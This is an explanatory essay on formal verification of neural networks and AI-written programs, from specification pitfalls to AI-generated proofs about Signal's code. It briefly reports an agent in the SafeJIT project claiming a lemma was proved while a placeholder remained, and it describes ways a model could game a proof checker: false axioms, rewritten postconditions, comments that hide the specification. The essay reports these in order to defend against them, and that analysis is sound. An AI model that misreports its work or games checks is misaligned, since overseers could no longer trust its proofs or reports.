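Agarwal also trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons to output at least 0.5 throughout a square. Interval bounds proved this for a part covering 49 per cent of the square, which contains infinitely many inputs, but failed from 64 per cent upwards. She attributes the failure to the second theorem. It more likely reflects the weakness of intervals. The 32 neurons divide the plane into at most 529 pieces, and a program can check each piece exactly in very little time. (It might find a counterexample, since the network was only 95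 per cent accurate on a grid of test points.)

Part of the second argument still holds for someone who can query a model but can't see its weights. In general, no finite number of answers then proves anything about inputs that haven't been tried. Agarwal also sensibly recommends that anyone making a safety claim state which inputs and which specification it covers, and which of the three properties they are giving up.

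### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter made mathematically rigorous, gives a statistical guarantee for networks of any size. It replaces the original classifier with a smoothed one, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the original network on each and returns the most common answer.

Suppose the noise on each colour value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the network answers "cat" on a proportion p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half. If the image moves a short distance, its noisy copies move with it, and their new distribution mostly overlaps the old one. In the worst case, the network answers "cat" exactly on one side of a flat boundary, and the image moves straight towards that boundary. Even then, "cat" keeps its majority until the image has moved σ × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p), so at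 least this distance is guaranteed for any network with the same p. Here Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a proportion p of a bell curve lies.

Nobody knows p exactly, but sampling gives a lower limit. If the network labels all of 1,000 noisy copies "cat", we can be 99.9 per cent confident that p is at least 0.993. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.25, the certified distance is about 0.62. If all of 100,000 copies agree, it rises to about 0.95, so using a hundred times as many copies extends the distance by roughly half.

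Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A distance of 0.95 would let one colour value change by almost its full range. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical photograph, each value changes by less than one step on the scale from 0 to 255.

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network, which may still be fragile. It can also be wrong if the sample was unrepresentative. A million certificates issued at 99.9 per cent confidence could include up to about a thousand false ones. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p but makes the images harder to recognise.

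### Proofs based on how a network works

Another approach uses an explanation of how a network works to shorten a proof about it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tries this on small transformers trained to return the largest number in a list. It proves lower bounds on the models' accuracy over all possible lists, rather than proving that the answer stays the same near one input.

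If the numbers run from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million lists of four numbers. A computer can test them all, which proves the exact accuracy. There are about 10<sup>18</sup> lists of ten, and testing them at a million a second would take over 36,000 years.

Now suppose the model gives each number an amount of attention that depends only on the number, and adds up the contributions to each possible answer's score. For a given largest number m and a given wrong answer, the proof can assume that every other position holds the number that most favors the wrong answer. If m still scores higher than every wrong answer, the model is right on all lists whose largest number is m. Checking every m takes at most 64 × 63 × 64, or about 258,000, calculations, plus a little arithmetic for the length of the list. Lists that the argument doesn't cover count as errors, so the result is a valid lower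 bound on the model's accuracy.

Real models are less tidy, but an explanation of how a model works helps with the proof. If the model attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output, the proof can treat that part precisely and use a crude bound for everything else. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound. A poor explanation makes the bound weaker or the proof longer, so the result also measures how good the explanation is. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding more of the mechanism shortens the proofs.

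Gross and colleagues studied models with only one layer, consisting of attention alone, and the main obstacle they identified will probably be worse in larger models. An explanation of a model always leaves small errors with no apparent pattern, and a proof has to assume that they all push in the same harmful direction. A thousand errors of 0.01 each would total 10 if they all had the same sign, but typically about 0.3 if their signs were random. Gross and colleagues suggest that later work might estimate the typical case instead, which would give up the worst-case guarantee.

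## Can the safety we want be written as a specification?

People can write a precise specification for some kinds of safety, such as "this machine never starts without a valid key", but nobody knows how to write one for "this machine never harms anyone". A proof covers only what the specification states, so anyone relying on the proof still has to ask whether the specification matches what they wanted.

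Even simple wishes are easy to get wrong. Suppose someone wants a routine that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in order. A routine that always returns an empty list meets this specification, since an empty list has no entries out of order. Adding conditions helps, but several plausible additions still allow wrong answers. If the input is 3, 1, 3:

| Specification | An output that meets it |
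|---|---|
| The output is in order | (empty list) |
| It also has as many entries as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| Every output value also occurs in the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| Every input value also occurs in the output | 1, 1, 3 |
| The output is in order, and each value occurs exactly as often as in the input | 1, 3, 3 |

The last version allows only the correct output when the entries are numbers. If they are employees sorted by department, it allows colleagues in the same department to come out in any order, and someone may have relied on their staying alphabetical. It also sets no limit on how long the routine can take.

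### How specifications go wrong

The first four specifications in the table are too weak. A specification can also contradict itself. Suppose the author forgets that lists can contain duplicates and requires each output entry to be larger than the one before. No output for 3, 1, 3 can then meet that requirement and keep both 3s. A normal sorting routine will fail verification, but one that loops forever on lists with duplicates will pass if the specification, like Hoare's division theorem, covers only runs that finish. A contradiction in the precondition is worse because it lets every program pass. For example, if the list must have fewer than five entries and more than ten, no input qualifies.

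Other specifications are precise and consistent but describe the wrong thing. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, give the example of a program that counts the cells in a diamond shape. The smallest diamond is one cell, and each larger one adds every cell that shares a side with the one before, which gives 1, 5, 13 and so on. A correct program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When the language model GPT-5.5 saw only this program, it wrote the specification "the result equals 2n(n − 1) + 1", and Frama-C proved it immediately. But this proof shows only that the program returns the value of the formula in its own code. If the programmer had typed n + 1 instead of n − 1, a specification copied from the code would have contained the same mistake, and the proof would still have succeeded.

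When GPT-5.5 also had the problem description, it wrote a specification that defined the count step by step, as the description does. This specification would have exposed the mistyped sign. But Frama-C couldn't prove that the correct program met it, because the proof needs induction, which its automatic solvers couldn't do.

A specification may also leave out the surroundings. The car in an earlier section needed 40 metres to stop, but on ice it might need 100. A proof that the car always brakes when an obstacle is 40 metres away would still be valid on ice, but the car could hit the obstacle.

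### How often language models get them wrong

Some tests of verified programming, such as the vericoding benchmark, give the AI system a finished specification. In practice, people usually start with a description in ordinary language, which a model may have to translate into a formal specification.

Wang and colleagues measured how well models write specifications when the program may be faulty. They collected 1,403 human-written C programs for 500 programming-contest problems. Of these programs, 500 were correct and 903 were incorrect. Three models received each problem's description with one of its programs and had to write a specification without knowing whether the program was correct. If the program is incorrect, a faithful specification should make verification fail.

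| Specifications for the 903 incorrect programs | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, and the program fails | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| Unfaithful, but the program still fails | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Follows the faulty program, which passes | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Too weak to expose the fault, so the program passes | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| Unclassified | 82 | 303 | 116 |
| Not valid in the specification language | 413 | 176 | 390 |

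At least one model wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the incorrect programs. Wang and colleagues classified the specifications approximately, by turning each one into checks that stop the program when it violates them and running the program on up to 40 contest tests. Their labels agreed only moderately with human analysis of 150 specifications. Their rule would also count a specification as faithful if it rejected every answer, right or wrong, so the true share may be lower. It may also be higher, because many of GPT-5.5's specifications were too complex for the method to classify. The models might also do better with extended reasoning, which was switched off.

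Incorrect programs passed verification in 185 of the 2,709 attempts (about 7 per cent), while correct programs passed in only 277 of 1,500 (about 18 per cent). So 40 per cent of the programs that passed were wrong. This share depends on how many programs were faulty to begin with, but even if half had been correct, about 27 per cent of those that passed would have been wrong.

For complicated programs, a failed verification is also little evidence that the program is incorrect. For programs with nested loops, verification failed with all 207 of the valid specifications that GPT-5.5 wrote for incorrect programs, but it also failed with 107 of the 112 it wrote for correct ones.

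Wang and colleagues then tried to stop the code from influencing the specification. The model first worked out the precondition and postcondition from the description alone. It then saw the code and repeatedly revised the specification in response to the verifier's messages. A model acting as judge could end the process even if verification was still failing. This raised the share of faithful specifications for incorrect programs from 25 to 29 per cent. But for GPT-5.5, the revisions reduced the number from 256 to 251. Wang and colleagues suspect that the verifier's messages can push a model towards describing the faulty program.

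They also compared formal specifications with HoarePrompt, a method in which a model reasons through a program in ordinary language and then judges whether it does what it is supposed to do. HoarePrompt was better at predicting which programs were correct. A proof against a specification written by a model may therefore be weaker evidence that a program is correct than the model's informal judgment.

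Models may have even more trouble with rarer languages. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tests 30 models on TLA+, which is used to describe distributed systems and has only a few hundred public examples. Models specialised in programming consistently did worse than general ones, which the paper attributes to patterns carried over from mainstream languages.

### Testing a specification

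One can test a specification before proving anything about a program. The simplest way is to check that it accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones for some sample inputs. For a sorting program, "the output is in order" is too weak a specification because it accepts an empty list as the output for every input. One can also ask a solver to find an input that meets the precondition. If the solver shows that none exists, the precondition contradicts itself.

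Mutation testing plants small errors in a correct program and checks whether the specification rejects the altered versions. For instance, a sorting routine altered to drop its last entry still satisfies the specification "the output is in order". If an altered version passes, the specification may be too weak, or the change may not have affected what the program does, and no algorithm can always tell which. Mutation testing also needs a correct program to start from, which the user often doesn't have.

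In round-trip translation, someone who hasn't seen the original request, or a second model, translates the formal specification back into ordinary language, and the user compares the two. This can reveal a missing condition, but a translator who recognises a specification for sorting may write "sorts the list", and so put the missing condition back. It may work better to write two specifications independently and have a solver look for an output that only one of them accepts. Given the second and last rows of the table, the solver might return 0, 0, 0, which anyone can see is wrong.

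Each of these methods needs a person who can recognise a wrong answer. A proof can't replace that person, because it would need a formal statement of what the person wanted, which would be another specification. A wrong answer is easy to recognise when the output is a list of three numbers, but much harder when it is a molecule that might cause cancer in twenty years.

### World models

Some researchers nevertheless want to prove that AI systems won't cause physical harm. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that powerful hardware should run only programs that carry a proof that they comply with rules set by people. Chip factories would sell only processors that make this check, and DNA synthesisers would not work without a proof of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specifications, with help from AI. In 2023 they thought the hard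 steps were writing the code and finding the proofs. AI systems have since become much better at both, so more of the remaining difficulty now lies in the specification.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that if a property can't be proved from a set of axioms, some structure satisfies the axioms but violates the property. But that structure may not be the real system. If the axioms leave out the lock on a door, there may be no proof that the door stays shut, even though the lock holds it. The argument does work for a finite computer that the axioms describe completely, although the proof may be far too long to find.

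The following year, both joined a group of seventeen that proposed a more general scheme. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee based on three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the model, or puts a limit on the probability that it won't. The world model is necessary because harm happens outside the computer. A specification that covers only a car's outputs, for example, can require the command "brake" but can't refer to collisions.

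Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible specifications on a scale from no specification to one that covers everything people might want in every situation. Hand-written rules for limited properties are level 3 of 7. They use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice to explain why it is hard to go much further. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person who follows it. A specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* is harmful, but nobody can reliably read a network's beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm. A measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, might track harm closely until a capable system starts to optimise for it. The measure could then reward advice that hurts people who don't complain.

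Safety is probably easier to specify for a whole system than for its parts. Nobody can formally define "pedestrian" for a camera's image classifier, but engineers can define a collision for the whole car.

The guarantee can't be better than the world model. Suppose a proof covers 1,000 steps, and the model has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong at each step. A formula from Dalrymple and colleagues then gives a probability of at least 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or only about 37 per cent, that the system will meet its specification in the real world. The figure of 0.1 per cent would have to come from observation.

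Human behaviour is especially hard to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could allow a range of behaviour and require the proof to cover all of it. This makes the proof more trustworthy but may make the system less useful. Suppose the model allows a pedestrian to run in any direction at up to 3 metres a second. A car that travels at 10 metres a second (36 kilometres an hour) and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 2 seconds to stop, and in that time the pedestrian can cover 6 metres. The car would therefore have to slow down for anyone within about 6 metres of its path, which on many city streets includes everyone on the pavement.

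Where people can't write the model by hand, a machine may have to learn it from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model while building a simpler symbolic version for a verifier to analyse. This is still mostly a research plan. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) says that accurate predictions would not be enough, because errors in what the system observes, remembers or does can still lead to unsafe decisions.

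### What does a DNA sequence do in a body?

Dalrymple and colleagues include DNA synthesis among their examples. The specification would reject sequences that someone could use to produce pathogens or toxic chemicals, and the world model would describe how molecular structures cause disease.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing Python programs, criticised such plans in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He estimated that a machine that had to prove the DNA it made was safe for humans would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since biologists don't know what all the DNA in the human body does. Current simulations support his view. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, chosen for its simplicity. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to do its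 damage. Even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't be enough, because, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects to the three-part scheme in general. He thinks it only moves the problem, because the developer must now convince everyone that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong and why, though he still wants to keep formal verification as one method among several.

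Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. Second, an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated plans against humanity would need an accurate model of the world, so if such systems are possible, accurate models are too. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

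I don't find the second answer convincing, because causing harm takes much less knowledge than ruling it out. A poisoner needs to know about only one poison, but someone who certifies a substance as harmless has to rule out every way it could hurt anybody. An attacker can also experiment and keep whatever works. The third answer is true, and explicit assumptions are valuable because outsiders can challenge them. But Hatfield-Dodds's direct analysis of threats could make the same assumptions explicit without a proof.

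### Proving something narrower

A better reply from supporters of provable safety is that engineers can design a system so that the part that needs a proof is simple. CSER gave the same answer to the argument from the halting problem. Tegmark and Omohundro describe hardware that checks a condition, such as a cryptographic signature, before it acts. A DNA synthesiser of this kind would have the specification "the machine makes a sequence only if an approved body has signed it". The specification does not mention cells or disease, and proving that the machine's control software meets it is a realistic aim. Biologists would still have to decide which sequences to sign, and they could make mistakes, but a user could not get an unsigned sequence just by requesting it.

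Dalrymple and colleagues similarly suggest synthesisers that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. A rule against every sequence on a list is easy to write, but changing one letter of a listed sequence gives a sequence that isn't on the list. The rule could also forbid anything that differs from a listed sequence in fewer than, say, 100 letters. That is also precise, but choosing the right number requires biological evidence. A rule about single sequences also doesn't stop someone from ordering two harmless fragments and joining them.

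Software is a more promising field for such specifications, because some apply to nearly every program. "The program never reads beyond the end of an array" means the same in a web browser as in a pacemaker, and nobody has to translate it from a customer's wishes. When an AI system translates old code into a newer language, the old program can serve as most of the specification, since the new one should give the same outputs. (It will then also reproduce the old program's mistakes.)

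Security is harder to specify than it may seem. Tegmark and Omohundro write that it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials, so this specification allows a break-in that the owner most likely wanted to prevent.

### The British programme

The largest publicly documented test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to an early version of its page (*Safeguarded AI*), the programme had £59 million in backing. Part of this went to six teams that studied how to align specifications with society's values. Ammann, the current director, recalls in a revised version of the page that the original plan in early 2024 was to show that frontier AI could bring real economic benefits in safety-critical fields.

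The plan included a single new organisation to develop the necessary machine learning. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists a budget of £18 million for it. ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. That November, ARIA (2025) explained that it would probably have chosen no team, because it now expected ordinary progress in AI to supply many of the abilities it needed. It moved its effort to tools for writing models and specifications and for checking proofs.

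Nora Ammann, another of the seventeen who proposed guaranteed safe AI, has since taken over from Dalrymple. In May 2026 ARIA revised the programme again to focus on these tools and on cybersecurity. It is now funding eight projects with £22 million to find out whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. ARIA says the projects range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

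This brings the programme closer to what its critics thought feasible, although ARIA gave the speed of AI progress, not the difficulty of modelling the world, as its reason for dropping the machine-learning competition. The programme hasn't given up its wider aim. Its list of possible applications still includes balancing energy grids and designing clinical trials, and a useful guarantee for either would need a model of something outside the computer.

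## How well do AI systems write programs with proofs?

AI systems can write many short programs along with proofs that the programs meet a given specification, though their success depends heavily on the language used. AI systems have also proved properties of widely used software, with people approving the specifications. Such work used to take experts years.

### Propose, check, repair

These systems usually work in a loop. A language model writes a program and a proof from a specification. A proof checker then accepts the result or returns error messages, which the model uses to try again until it succeeds or runs out of attempts.

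For example, this Dafny program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```
method Sum(n: nat) returns (s: int)
    ensures 2 * s == n * (n + 1)
{
    s := 0;
    var i := 0;
    while i < n
        invariant i <= n
        invariant 2 * s == i * (i + 1)
    {
        i := i + 1;
        s := s + i;
    }
}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification. An invariant is a claim that is true when the loop starts and after every pass. Suppose a model first writes the program without the two invariants. The program is already correct, but Dafny can't prove the `ensures` line because it relies almost entirely on invariants to reason about a loop. The model then adds the second invariant. Dafny confirms that each pass preserves it but still rejects the program, because it can establish only that i is at least n when the loop stops. Once the model adds `i <= n`, Dafny can conclude that i equals n,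 and the proof succeeds.

With a sound checker, nobody has to rely on a model's account of its own work, which can be wrong. In *SafeJIT* (2026), AI agents verified an engine that turns programs into machine code as they run. One agent reported that it had proved a lemma when the proof still contained `sorry`, which Lean users write in place of a missing proof. The agent found the gap and filled it in the next step.

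The checker only tests whether a proof establishes the statement in the file, so the model must not be free to change that statement or add assumptions. Lean allows users to declare new axioms, even false ones, and to define new notation and proof commands. *AXLE* (2026) warns that a file can therefore compile without proving what its reader thinks it proves. AXLE's strict checker compares the theorems in the submission with the intended ones, which it takes from a separate file, and rejects any axiom other than three standard ones.

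### Solvers and proof assistants

Dafny and Verus both pass their proof obligations to an automatic solver. Verus adds specifications and proofs to Rust, a language for fast, low-level software. The author supplies hints, such as the invariants above, intermediate claims or auxiliary lemmas, and the solver fills in the routine steps. If the solver fails, the author often has to guess which hint is missing.

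In Lean, the author usually builds the proof from commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved. For the sum formula, an induction tactic can leave one goal for n = 0 and another for the step from n to n + 1, and an algebra tactic can finish both. Lean shows the remaining goals after every tactic, so it's easier than in Dafny to see where a proof is stuck, but the author usually has to supply more of the steps. The kernel checks the finished proof, so a faulty tactic can't get a false theorem accepted. A Dafny user has to trust both the solver and the program that translates the code into questions for it.

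### The vericoding benchmark

In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues released a set of 12,504 formal specifications to measure what they call vericoding, in which a model writes both a program and its proof from a specification. They took tasks from programming exercises, earlier verification benchmarks and the documentation of numerical libraries, and used language models to translate many of them between Dafny, Verus and Lean. They discarded tasks that failed quality checks and tested nine general-purpose models, without special training, on the rest. Each model had five attempts per task, or ten for a difficult set of tasks on arithmetic with very long numbers.

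One task from that set is to add two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The specification requires the value of the output list to equal the sum of the values of the two input lists. A program could evade the task by converting both lists to ordinary integers, adding them and converting the result back. In the Verus version, the function that gives a list's value can be used only in specifications, so the program can't call it.

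Bursuc and colleagues also tried to block outright cheating. They rejected solutions that contained `sorry` or assumed something false. The models could write only in marked gaps, so they couldn't replace a postcondition with one that is always true. Bursuc and colleagues also foresaw that a model could open a comment in one gap and close it in a later one, so that the checker would ignore the specification in between, but no model tried this.

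| Share of tasks solved | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| At least one of the nine models | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
| At least one, on tasks from VERINA | 87.3% | 46.8% | 25.4% |
| At least one, on arithmetic with long numbers | 48.4% | 4.8% | 12.9% |

The best single model was Claude Opus 4.1 for Dafny and GPT-5 for the other two languages. The figures in the second row, which Bursuc and colleagues report as their main results, allow at least 45 attempts per task.

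VERINA is an earlier Lean benchmark with 189 tasks, most of which also have Dafny and Verus versions here, so the choice of problems probably explains little of the large differences in that row. Verus, unlike Dafny, also requires a proof that machine arithmetic doesn't overflow, the problem with `abs` in the first section. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Lean did worst because models had learned it mainly from mathematics rather than from programs. The models also saw the remaining goals only five times per task, whereas a person writing Lean sees them all the time.

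The overall Lean figure also depends on which tasks are included. About a quarter of the Lean tasks used a new feature for reasoning about programs, and the models solved only 7.6 per cent of these, compared with about a third of the others. The figure leaves out a further 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications, of which at least one model solved 41.8 per cent.

The models usually wrote the implementations easily but struggled with the proofs. Longer solutions failed more often, and adding a description of the task in ordinary language didn't help significantly.

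A model can solve a task with a valid proof of something other than what the task's author intended. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five solutions for each combination of language and source. They found that about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and that another 15 per cent were poor translations of the original.

Models do better when the program already exists and they only have to supply the proof. On 782 Dafny programs of this kind, the best result rose from 68 per cent in June 2024 to 89 per cent with Claude Opus 4.1. (Bursuc and colleagues also report 96 per cent, but that counts programs that any of the models verified, so it isn't comparable with the 68 per cent for a single model.)

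Most of the vericoding tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, so these results are weak evidence about large programs. Existing tests of verification can also be too easy because someone may already have worked out the lemmas and definitions that a proof needs. *SeVerus* (2026) turns verified Rust code into a series of levels, each with more of the original proof removed. An agent that succeeds only on the early levels still needs part of the proof written for it.

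### Whole systems

Before AI could help, verifying seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system), took roughly twenty person-years, according to *Pre-QED* (2026). CompCert, a C compiler proven to produce machine code that matches the original program's behavior, took six years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. These are probably also person-years, since the article gives seL4's twenty simply as years.

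Large proofs suit AI agents because they can be split into parts. If a sorting routine calls another routine to swap two entries, the proof about sorting needs only the specification of the swap, not its code or its proof. Two agents can therefore work on the two proofs at the same time. In the *SafeJIT* project, the remaining functions took three days once the specifications were in place and several agents were working in parallel.

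The finished proof was about 75 times as long as the code. A human team would try hard to avoid such a long proof, but *SafeJIT* reports that tools for making proofs more mechanical saved more effort than trying to shorten them. Long proofs still take computing time to check. The build grew to over 1,400 jobs, and some single proofs took tens of minutes of processor time.

Smaller projects have also become faster. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describes a proof about Move's borrow checker, which restricts how programs in that programming language may share references to data. The work took 27 working days with AI, compared with an estimated five to six months without it. That would be four or five times as fast, but nobody did the work both ways, and Lean FRO has an interest in showing that Lean works well with AI.

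### AlphaProof Code

The largest of these projects concerns Signal's encryption, which also protects messages on WhatsApp and Google Messages. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) reports that AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of `libsignal`, the reference implementation of Signal's protocol. The paper describes these as the first proofs to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

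The proofs cover the protocol's PQXDH handshake, which lets two people agree on a secret key even if one of them is offline, and its Triple Ratchet, which then keeps changing the keys as they exchange messages. The agents proved that the handshake keeps its key secret and that the protocol authenticates the participants. They also proved forward secrecy and post-compromise security. Forward secrecy means that someone who steals the current keys can't use them to read earlier messages. Post-compromise security means that the conversation can become secure again after a theft, once the thief no longer has access to the device.

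Chaudhuri and colleagues use two standard kinds of security proof. A symbolic proof assumes that encryption cannot be broken without the right key. A computational proof is more realistic because it allows an attacker to guess. It shows that an attacker with limited computing power is very unlikely to succeed, provided that certain mathematical problems are hard.

The work began with specifications, which people wrote with the help of models. Agents also wrote a formal description of AArch64, the instruction set of 64-bit Arm processors, including how instructions change memory and how Linux runs a process. Other agents then wrote the proofs. According to Tom's Hardware, just over 1.2 million lines of Lean concern the protocol, and 5.3 million show that the compiled program behaves as the specifications require. (The summary of Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s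 Protocol with Gemini*, mentions only "over three million lines".)

Most of the proof is about the compiled program because errors can enter between a protocol's design and the instructions a processor runs. Proving properties of the machine code instead of the source code removes the need to trust the compiler, but it requires trusting the formal description of the processor.

#### What people reviewed

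According to DeepMind, as quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026), experts read every specification, and agents then audited the proof and marked about one per cent of the codebase for people to examine.

A reader of Schneier's blog asked who would read the proof's six million lines of Lean. Nobody needs to read most of them, because Lean's kernel checks every step. People do need to read the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that the proof relies on.

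DeepMind has published the specifications and the proof, so outsiders can run the check themselves. This makes the result much easier to confirm than most of what AI companies report about their systems.

#### What the proof leaves out

The agents verified a harness, which is a small program that calls `libsignal`, compiled together with the library code it uses. They didn't prove everything about the library. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the harness covers one-to-one sessions and messaging. An app could include extra code that secretly copies every message, and the theorem would still hold.

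The choice of harness can greatly affect what a proof covers. *Pre-QED* gives the example of a harness that opens a file-like object, reads from it once and closes it. This is enough for fuzzing, which needs only a quick way to feed random data to a library, but a proof about this harness doesn't cover a program that reads twice. *Pre-QED* therefore proposes harnesses that represent every program that uses the library correctly, and argues that the main difficulty has moved from proving something to deciding what to prove. Chaudhuri and colleagues reached a similar conclusion because most of their effort went into specifications.

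The proof also assumes that the most basic cryptographic routines do what they are supposed to do. Libnanews' *Signal* explains that they enter the proof as contracts and assumptions. It adds that PQXDH protects the secrecy of messages against future quantum computers, but that its authentication still depends on a classical assumption.

#### How much the result shows

The agents found no new vulnerabilities in the code they examined. To test whether they would have proved faulty code secure too, perhaps because the specifications were too weak, the researchers put two old bugs back into an isolated copy of the code. In both cases, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), the system produced a proof that the altered version was insecure. This is stronger evidence than a failure to prove it secure, which might only have meant that the agents weren't good enough. But two bugs are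 a small sample, and because both were already known, the people who wrote the specifications could have had them in mind.

The project took four weeks. Even if the paper's nine authors had all worked on it full-time, that would be less than one person-year, compared with twenty for seL4. The comparison somewhat overstates AI's advantage, because seL4 is a different kind of program and its developers had to do much of the work for the first time. The four weeks may also not include time spent developing AlphaProof Code itself. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation also sped up the analysis, and that Google did not disclose the cost. Such a project could still be too expensive for most software.

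### Proving Rust code that people already use

Much of the code behind encryption is in Rust, and several teams have verified such code at the source-code level. The tool Aeneas translates Rust functions into Lean, where people or agents can prove their properties. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) applies this method to SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. The project has released verified code and proofs for SHA-3, a standard method for computing a file's fingerprint, and ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. Signal, Lean FRO and the Beneficial AI Foundation also have a joint project, Signal Shot, to verify Signal's protocol and its Rust implementation in Lean.

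Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* describes practical difficulties. The company sells verification services, so it has little reason to exaggerate them. The company's method handles only safe Rust, in which the compiler rules out most memory errors. Programmers can turn off some of those checks in blocks marked `unsafe`, and parts of Signal's software contain many such blocks. The company suggests proving the safe core first and using other tools for the rest. DeepMind's approach doesn't face this problem, because machine code doesn't distinguish between safe and unsafe Rust.

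Runtime Verification also had to rewrite one function from Plonky3, a cryptographic library, before verifying it. The proof covers the rewritten function, so someone still has to show that the original does the same thing.

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) presents CryptoProver, a system that adds specifications and proofs in Verus to a library without changing its executable code. People supply contracts for the library's public functions, along with trusted definitions, axioms and facts about arithmetic. The system works out specifications for the internal functions and proves that the code satisfies both these specifications and the public contracts.

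For curve25519-dalek, a library that Signal uses for elliptic-curve cryptography, this took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99 in AI model fees, not counting the human work of preparing the contracts and the trusted collection. CryptoProver constructed a new proof, but the library already had one, so the system's other target, an implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher, is a better test of whether it can verify something new. It succeeded there too, but only for the portable version of the code. The proof doesn't cover the code's faster versions for processors that can handle several numbers at once.

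The proof of curve25519-dalek concerns the kind of low-level routine that DeepMind's proof of Signal assumes is correct. The two proofs can't be combined directly, because the first is about Rust source code in Verus and the second is about machine code in Lean. Combining them would require showing that the contracts mean the same thing in both systems and that the compiler preserves the properties CryptoProver proved about the source.

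## How can a program with an accepted proof still fail?

A program with an accepted proof can still fail if one of the proof's assumptions is false, or if the checker accepted an invalid proof. False assumptions are common and tend to occur at the boundary between what was proved and what was not. Invalid proofs that get past a checker used to be rare, but within a few weeks in the summer of 2026, people using AI systems found several ways to produce them.

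For a theorem about whole numbers, the trusted base (everything the proof relies on) is little more than the checker and the statement of the theorem. For a program it is much larger and can include assumptions about the network or the disk.

### Unproved code, and the runtime beneath it

lean-zip is a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved in Lean. According to one of its main theorems, anyone who compresses less than a gigabyte of data and then decompresses the result gets the original data back. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog kirancodes.me, describes an attempt in April 2026 to break it. The author removed the theorems and the documentation, so that nothing would reveal that the code had proofs, and gave the rest to a Claude agent along with a set of bug-finding tools. The agent started 16 fuzzers, which are programs that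 run other programs on automatically generated inputs. In about 19 hours they ran the library 105,823,818 times.

The fuzzers found no memory errors, such as reading past the end of an array, in the library's own code. That is a strong result, because such errors have occurred in compression software written in C for decades. But the agent found two faults elsewhere.

The first was in the part that opens archives. It reads the size of each file from the archive's header and tries to allocate that much memory. If the header of a tiny archive lists a file of several exabytes, the allocation fails and the program crashes. The `unzip` command avoids this by comparing the listed size with the actual size of the archive. The agents who wrote lean-zip had proved nothing about this part, so the crash doesn't contradict any theorem.

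The second fault was in Lean's runtime, which manages memory for every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, using the extra space for its own records. If n is close to 2<sup>64</sup>, the sum wraps round to a small number, so the runtime reserves a tiny buffer and the program can write far past its end. The fault affected every version of Lean at the time. The binary search that Bentley proved correct had the same mistake. The runtime is written in C++, and every proof about a Lean program relies on the runtime working correctly, so no theorem about lean-zip could have exposed the fault.

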